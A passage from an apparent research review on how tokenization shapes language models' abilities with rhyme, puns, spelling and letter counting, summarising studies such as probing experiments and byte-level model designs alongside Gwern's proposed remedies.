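Liao and Shi (2026) tested the effect of tokenization more directly in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*. They collected 200 rhyming word pairs and 200 non-rhyming pairs, leaving out rhymes whose last three letters match. They then trained probes to tell the two groups apart, using the models' internal values for either the ordinary words or the same words with slashes between the letters (b/o/y for "boy"). Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

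| Model | Best accuracy, ordinary words | Best accuracy, separated letters |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 72.4% | 83.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.7% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 85.1% |

The gains were largest for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3. Both use essentially the same tokenizer as GPT-3. This is good evidence that the encoding does some harm. ByT5, which reads bytes and has only 300 million parameters, scored 80.1%, about the same as Llama 3 8B scored with ordinary words.

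However, every model was already well above chance without the slashes, so the models had some of the information they needed despite the tokenizer. The slashes also add tokens and therefore computation, which could account for part of the gain.

When Liao and Shi asked the models whether two words rhymed, separating the letters did not reliably help. This agrees with the failed experiments of 2020. The probes usually did best on the middle layers of a network, so a model can contain useful information about sound that its answers don't reflect.

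Training on IPA worked better. Liao and Shi trained Llama 3.1 8B on 4,200 examples. Of these, 3,000 were general conversations, some with the IPA for a word or two added, and the rest were exercises in rhyming, counting syllables and converting words to phonemes. The model improved at all three tasks on words it had not trained on, but its scores fell by about one percentage point on each of two general tests.

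Gwern had proposed a similar remedy. Some of the improvement may have come from practising the exercises rather than from the IPA. Either way, the only change to the vocabulary was a pair of markers around the IPA text, so a model's rhyming can improve without a new encoding.

Liao and Shi also compared words whose tokens match their syllables with words whose tokens cut across them, as when a tokenizer splits "musical" into "mus" and "ical". For most models, the probes predicted pronunciation and the number of syllables better when the tokens matched. The syllable result is less informative than it seems, because a probe can get the number of syllables in a matching word right by counting its tokens.

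### Rhyme in Chinese and Greek

In Chinese, even a tokenizer that kept every character separate would not show a model how words sound, because the characters don't spell out their pronunciation. Models have learned the pronunciations anyway. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) found that models generally did better than people at converting characters to pinyin, the official spelling of Chinese in Latin letters.

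The models were much worse at using this knowledge. In one test, Yue, Shen and Lu replaced the characters in common four-character idioms with others that sound the same, and asked for the original idiom. GPT-4o could convert the altered version to pinyin 99.6% of the time, and the pinyin to the idiom 94.6% of the time. But it could get directly from the altered version to the idiom only 61.8% of the time.

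They also asked models to write a sentence that rhymed with a line from a song. GPT-4o succeeded 83% of the time when only the last syllable had to rhyme, but 7% when the last two did. DeepSeek-V3 got similar scores, 82% and 8%. DeepSeek-R1, which shares V3's base model but writes out its reasoning before answering, got 97% and 85%. The tokenizer can't explain R1's higher scores. As with arithmetic, these models have often learned the facts they need but have to write out the intermediate steps to use them.

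The results in Greek look far worse, but they are harder to interpret. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026), in *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, asked models to classify rhymes by the position of the stress and several finer features. Claude 4.5 scored highest, at 54%. They also asked for poems with specific types of rhyme, and fewer than 4% met the requirements. When a rule-based program checked each draft and sent back the errors, Claude 3.7 reached 73%.

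Poems outside the 4% may still have rhymed. One of Claude 3.7's drafts rhymed the Greek words for "hard" and "treasure", but the program rejected it because the words also share the consonant before the stressed vowel, which the requested type of rhyme didn't allow. The classification scores may also be too low, because the wrong answers listed in the appendix include "BETWEEN" and "GIVEN", which look like words that the scoring program picked out of longer replies.

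Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina suspect that tokenizers are partly to blame, because they split Greek words without regard to syllables, but did not test this. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its classification score from 8% to 50%, but several other models did worse with that prompt.

### Puns on sound and puns on meaning

Some puns depend on sound, such as "I bought a boat because it was for sail", where the reader has to think of "sale". Others use a single word with two meanings, such as "hit" in a joke about a ball that "hit me". If models have trouble with sounds in particular, they should do worse on the first kind.

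In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) had eight models explain 150 puns on words with two meanings and 150 puns on sound. One of the researchers, who has degrees in linguistics, rated the explanations for accuracy and completeness. Nearly every model did better on the puns with two meanings, and the puns on sound more often led to made-up explanations. Only GPT-4o explained a fairly high proportion of the puns on sound well.

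This supports Gwern's view that sound is a weak point, but it doesn't show that tokenization is the reason. "Sail" and "sale" are spelled differently, so a model that read letters instead of tokens would still have to know that they sound the same. Puns on sound also leave out one of the two words, which the model has to supply. *PunGraph* (2026) tested this step with a small Qwen model and found that the words it suggested often didn't sound enough like the one in the joke.

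Models can also mistake a sentence for a pun because it has the form of one, even when the wordplay doesn't work. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2025) spoiled puns by replacing the key word, such as changing "dragon" to "brag gone" in "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon." When the replacement sounded similar but made no sense, GPT-4o correctly classified the sentence as not a pun only 33% of the time.

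Zangari and colleagues suspect that tokenization contributes to these errors. But GPT-4o's best score on any kind of replacement was only 59%, and one kind used random words that sounded nothing like the original. Not knowing how words sound can't explain why it accepted those as puns. It had apparently learned that sentences with this structure are usually puns.

Some models take speech as input, so they receive the sound itself. *Words at Play* (2026) tested such models on spoken puns, and most were still significantly better at locating puns that use one word with two meanings than puns that use words that sound alike. Even with audio input, a model may rely on text. When Yue and colleagues gave their Chinese sound comparisons to an audio model, it often began by transcribing the speech and then compared the words in pinyin.

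## Letters inside words: spelling, anagrams and models that read bytes

Spelling is a more direct test of Gwern's diagnosis than rhyme, because putting spaces or hyphens between a word's letters is enough to show them to GPT-3.

### What spacing changed

GPT-3's tokenizer turns the word "cheese", together with the space before it, into one number, 9891, which doesn't show how the word is spelled. If a user types C-H-E-E-S-E instead, GPT-3 receives 34, 12, 39, 12, 36, 12, 36, 12, 50, 12, 36. Each 12 is a hyphen, and 36 appears three times because the word contains three Es.

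To solve an anagram, a model has to find a word with exactly the same letters as the puzzle. A scrambled word is rarely common enough to have its own token, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments that usually have nothing in common with the token for the answer. If both are written with spaces between the letters, they contain the same tokens in a different order. Gwern reported that adding the spaces seemed to improve GPT-3's anagrams considerably.

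He got a similar result with acrostics, poems in which the first letters of the lines spell out a word. GPT-3 failed at them when he entered them normally and succeeded when he separated those letters. A line that begins with "Sally" begins with an S, but if the tokenizer splits the name into "Sal", "l" and "y", the token for S never appears.

Gwern also tried letter analogies like those the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has studied. His page gives the example "abc : abcd :: ijk : ijl" (abc is to abcd as ijk is to ijl). This is probably a misprint, because ijl fits the usual version of the puzzle, in which abc changes to abd, while adding the next letter to ijk would give ijkl. GPT-3 got the example wrong without spaces between the letters and right with them, but even with spaces it couldn't solve every analogy of this kind.

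GPT-3's improvement when the letters are separated supports the tokenization diagnosis better than its failures do. It could fail at an anagram because the prompt is poor, because it can't search through possible words, or because it doesn't know the letters. If it solves the same puzzle once the letters are separated, it already had most of what it needed apart from the letters. But Gwern gave no success rates, and separating the letters also adds tokens, which give the model more computation and could explain some of the improvement.

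Seeing separate letters is not always enough for a model to learn to reverse them. A LessWrong user trained a small version of GPT-Neo on rows of spaced letters followed by the same letters in reverse, and it didn't learn the pattern. When the user numbered the letters, as in "1 W 2 O 3 R 4 D", it learned right away. The user suspected that the model had trouble telling nearby positions apart. A model that read single characters could have the same problem.

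### How a model learns to spell

If a token is only a number, it is surprising that a model can spell at all. An investigation published on LessWrong illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone sits in a room with a vast amount of English text, written as token numbers from 0 to 50,256. They know that 26 of the numbers stand for the capital letters, but not which ones. Given 9891, they have to produce the eleven numbers for C-H-E-E-S-E. GPT-3 learned to do this without even being told that there was an alphabet. In 2022, Liu and colleagues at Google called this ability the "spelling miracle".

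The investigator tested a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave the example of "table" spelled T-A-B-L-E, then asked for the spelling of another token. The test covered roughly 30,000 tokens, about 60% of GPT-3's vocabulary, and the model spelled about 85% of them correctly. Another LessWrong user found GPT-2 terrible at this, even with several examples in the prompt. The two models use the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't explain the difference.

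*Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) measured how much information about spelling the token table itself contains. The researchers trained a probe to write out a token's letters one at a time, using only that token's row from the table. It could spell about a third of GPT-2's vocabulary. This result isn't comparable with the 85%, because GPT-3 is much larger and used its whole network to answer.

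*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) suggests that the rest of the network matters for spelling. The models it tested could spell single tokens, but a simple linear probe could not extract the letters from their token tables. A table may still show which letters a word contains without showing their order. In 2022, Kaushal and Mahowald found that a probe on the table of GPT-J, an open model similar to GPT-3, could detect whether a token contained a given letter, such as K, with about 94% accuracy.

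A model can learn spelling from ordinary text in several ways. Some text spells words out, as in "isotope i s o t o p e". Alphabetical lists and word games also give clues. If "this" often comes shortly after "the" in alphabetical lists, the two words probably start with the same letter.

Typos help because a misspelled word usually has different and shorter tokens, while the context still shows which word the writer meant.

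Grammar gives weaker clues. An English adverb probably contains an L and a Y, and a plural noun probably contains an S. Kaushal and Mahowald tested how much a probe could learn about letters from grammatical information alone. The probe learned something about them, but far too little to explain the 94%.

They thought it might matter more that the same word can be split into tokens in several ways, because a model predicts text better if it learns that the different splits are the same word. To test this, they trained small models to predict a word from its neighbours, and randomly changed how some words were split. For example, "schematics" might become "schematic" and "s" instead of its usual "sche", "mat" and "ics". The models learned most about letters when 10% of words had their splits changed. With more variation they learned less, perhaps because each token then appeared less often.

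Tokenization can hide information about spelling, but it can also supply some. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) compared models trained with different tokenizers and data, and traced the models' knowledge of letters both to the tokenizer and to sources that don't depend on it.

GPT-3's spelling mistakes also show that some information about sound survived the encoding. Many are phonetically plausible, such as NICKSON for "Nixon". One commenter suggested that GPT-3 learned spelling partly from human misspellings, which tend to follow the sound of a word. Rhymes could have a similar effect. If a model has learned to spell "beat" and its training text often rhymes that word with "complete", it might spell "complete" with "eat" at the end.

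### Counting letters

The question "How many r's are in strawberry?" became famous because even large models answered two. The usual explanation is tokenization, since GPT-4's tokenizer can split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 15.25% of 7,790 English words.

*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) argues that tokenization is not the main cause of these counting errors. Models usually recognized letters that appeared once in a word, but made far more errors when a letter was repeated. If the models lacked information about which letters a word contained, they should have had trouble with single letters too.

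Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested whether tokenization causes letter-counting errors. They asked models to count letters in 500 English words, then forced the tokenizer to split each word into single letters. Neither this nor adding dashes, spaces or commas helped, so they rejected tokenization as the cause.

I think that conclusion is too strong. The models had learned from text made mostly of longer tokens, so the test can't show how well they would have counted if they had learned from letters. It does show that making the letters visible in a prompt is not enough to fix the models' counting.

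Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, got a very different result with random strings of a's and b's. They gave GPT-4o-mini 1,000 strings in each length range, either as ordinary text or in a format that made each letter a separate item. The table shows how often the model counted the a's correctly, both when it answered directly and when it wrote out a running count first.

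| Letters in string | Direct, ordinary text | Direct, separate letters | Written steps, ordinary text | Written steps, separate letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 30.1% | 50.7% | 45.7% | 96.8% |
| 20–30 | 15.1% | 15.8% | 9.1% | 81.6% |
| 30–40 | 6.4% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 56.1% |

With longer strings, separating the letters hardly helped GPT-4o-mini unless it also wrote out its steps. Writing out the steps without separating the letters made it less accurate. When it wrote out its steps, separating the letters also raised its accuracy at reversing random strings of 5 to 10 characters from 46% to 70%.

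The choice of strings may explain much of the disagreement with Xu and Ma. A model has many chances to learn how "berry" is spelled, but little need to learn how many a's are in a fragment like "abaa". Tokenization therefore obscures the letters of a random string more than those of an English word.

Some models may encode a word's letters but fail to use them when answering. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked small open models 10,000 letter-counting questions whose answers were 1, 2 or 3 equally often. The models had to answer immediately, and most scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1 whatever the word. Yet in most layers, a probe could recover the correct count from the models' internal values more than 80% of the time, including for questions the models got wrong.

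Datta and colleagues found that the last layers shifted probability away from the correct answer. They conclude that the models often compute the count but fail to express it. As with the rhyme probes, the probe results alone don't show that the models use this information, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that tokenization leaves a model with no information about letters.

Models also struggle to count things other than letters. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested how well models count the items in a list. They scored 7 to 24 percentage points higher on random strings than on the comparison items, although each string took about four times as many tokens. In another test, a Qwen model given 11 items answered "12" 85% of the time.

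*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence that hiding letters from a model harms its performance. Rabe, Clymo and Dong trained pairs of models on the same data in the same order. In one model of each pair, they added information about each token's letters and their positions to that token's row in the token table. The tokens stayed the same, and the amount of computation hardly changed.

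In the largest models, with about 900 million parameters, the added information about letters raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither model could reverse a word, and both usually repeated it forwards. So the missing letters were part of the problem, but small models with the letters still got most of the questions wrong.

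The added letters also made training more efficient. Rabe and colleagues estimate that a normal model would need about 8% more computation to predict text equally well. In 2021, Itzhak and Levy put spelling information into the table before training and found no significant effect on how quickly the model learned. The results may differ because Rabe and colleagues' method supplies the letters throughout training.

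Written reasoning removes much of the difficulty for a capable model. GPT-4o got 82.4% of Xu and Ma's letter counts right when it answered directly, and all of them when it reasoned first. A model can write out a word's letters from its learned spelling and then count them one at a time, much as GPT-3.5 could regroup the digits in a sum by copying it with commas. It can also write a short program to count the letters, and this method made no errors in Xu and Ma's tests.

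In January 2026, Rabe and colleagues reported that small changes to the strawberry question could still cause recent models to answer incorrectly. The controlled studies used small or older models, so they don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 count letters without written reasoning.

### Gwern's proposed remedies

Gwern's simplest proposal was to give models characters instead of tokens once they could handle longer inputs. At about three characters per token, a model that could read 60,000 characters at once could read the equivalent of 20,000 tokens, nearly ten times GPT-3's limit.

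He also suggested "BPE dropout", which randomly varies how the tokenizer splits words during training and sometimes splits them into single letters. The model would then have to learn that the different versions are equivalent. Kaushal and Mahowald's experiment gives this some support, though it also suggests that too much variation would be counterproductive.

A less demanding option was to mix a little text split into characters into the training data. Gwern thought 1% or less might be enough. Alternatively, developers could start training with characters and gradually switch to tokens. The extra space that characters take up would matter less early in training, when the model hasn't yet learned to use distant context.

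Both random splitting and mixed training would let the finished model keep its usual tokenizer. These proposals fit better with the claim that models need to learn about letters than with the claim that models must always read letters.

### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model replaces multi-letter tokens with raw bytes, so it usually reads English one letter at a time. The main problem is the extra computation. If bytes make a text three times as long, a standard model has to process three times as many positions and make about nine times as many comparisons in attention, the operation that relates each position to earlier ones.

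*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the computation needed to process bytes. A model can process every byte but replace attention with a mechanism whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Or it can combine the bytes into groups, so that most of the network has fewer positions to process.

*Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) uses the grouping approach. A small encoder reads the bytes, and a boundary predictor estimates how likely each byte is to end a group. The main language model then processes the groups, and the system copies each group's result back to the positions of its bytes. A small decoder predicts the next byte from these results and the encoder's information about individual bytes. The model can therefore work with groups internally while still reading and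 writing letters.

Fixed-size groups of bytes take little compute to form but often cut through words. Splitting at spaces avoids this only in languages that put spaces between words. *SOMBRERO* (2026) explains that the Byte Latent Transformer, which Pagnoni and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a separate byte-level model to measure how uncertain the next byte is. After "strawb", for example, "erry" is easy to predict, so those letters can share a group. The next word is harder to predict, so its beginning is a good place to start a new group.

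H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu introduced in 2025, learns where to split text as the rest of the model trains. Gwern lists both systems in his *‘LM tokenization’ directory*, a collection of links he has continued to update.

Access to letters should make spelling easier to learn, and the small byte-level model ByT5 did well for its size in the rhyme probes. But Rabe and colleagues could not get a model to reverse words, which suggests that bytes alone would not solve every character-level task. A byte-level model would still have to learn to count and rearrange letters.

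Sources also disagree about how much extra computation models need to read bytes or characters instead of tokens. Gwern pointed to ByT5 and MegaByte, another byte-level model, as evidence that a well-designed model needs relatively little. Rabe and colleagues say that character-level models can match or beat token-based ones trained on the same text, but only with far more computation. They think that grouping may eventually make tokenizers obsolete, but that its complexity makes it risky for a large training run.

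Byte-level and token-based models are hard to compare fairly because a model that processes every letter also does more computation on the same text. If it performs better, the extra computation may be the reason. *Byte Language Models* (October 2026) varies the amount of computation separately from the choice of bytes or tokens. It gives token-based models more computation by reusing their layers, and byte-level models less by activating only part of the network at a time. Its byte-level models never group bytes together.

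Developers may not have to train byte-level models from scratch. Bolmo, described in *SOMBRERO*, converts a trained token-based model into a byte-level one by training the new model to imitate the old one. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* takes the same general approach, using H-Net's design.

### Why the laboratories kept tokens

None of the leading laboratories has announced a main model that reads bytes instead of tokens. After GPT-3, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, which increased the vocabulary from about 50,000 tokens to about 100,000. More words and long fragments therefore have their own token, which hides more of their letters from the model.

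In a later LessWrong discussion, Gwern guessed that an OpenAI researcher had chosen byte-pair encoding in about 2017 because it was convenient and already available in a software library. In his account, no one expected the choice to matter years later, but by then the models had become important enough that OpenAI wanted to keep new ones compatible with the old.

He also thought there was little money in fixing it, because better poetry would earn OpenAI less than better answers to questions or more computing power to serve its users. OpenAI had changed the tokenizer for its programming model, Codex, because more efficient tokens let it fit more code into its input, which mattered to customers like GitHub. Gwern expected laboratories to abandon the old encoding eventually, probably when they redesigned their models for some other reason.

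This is Gwern's interpretation, not OpenAI's account, but it fits what has happened since. It also suggests that a saving in training computation might persuade a laboratory to change. If Rabe and colleagues' result holds for large models, their 8% saving would be very valuable to a company training them. But their method works with existing tokenizers, so adopting it would give laboratories one less reason to switch to bytes.
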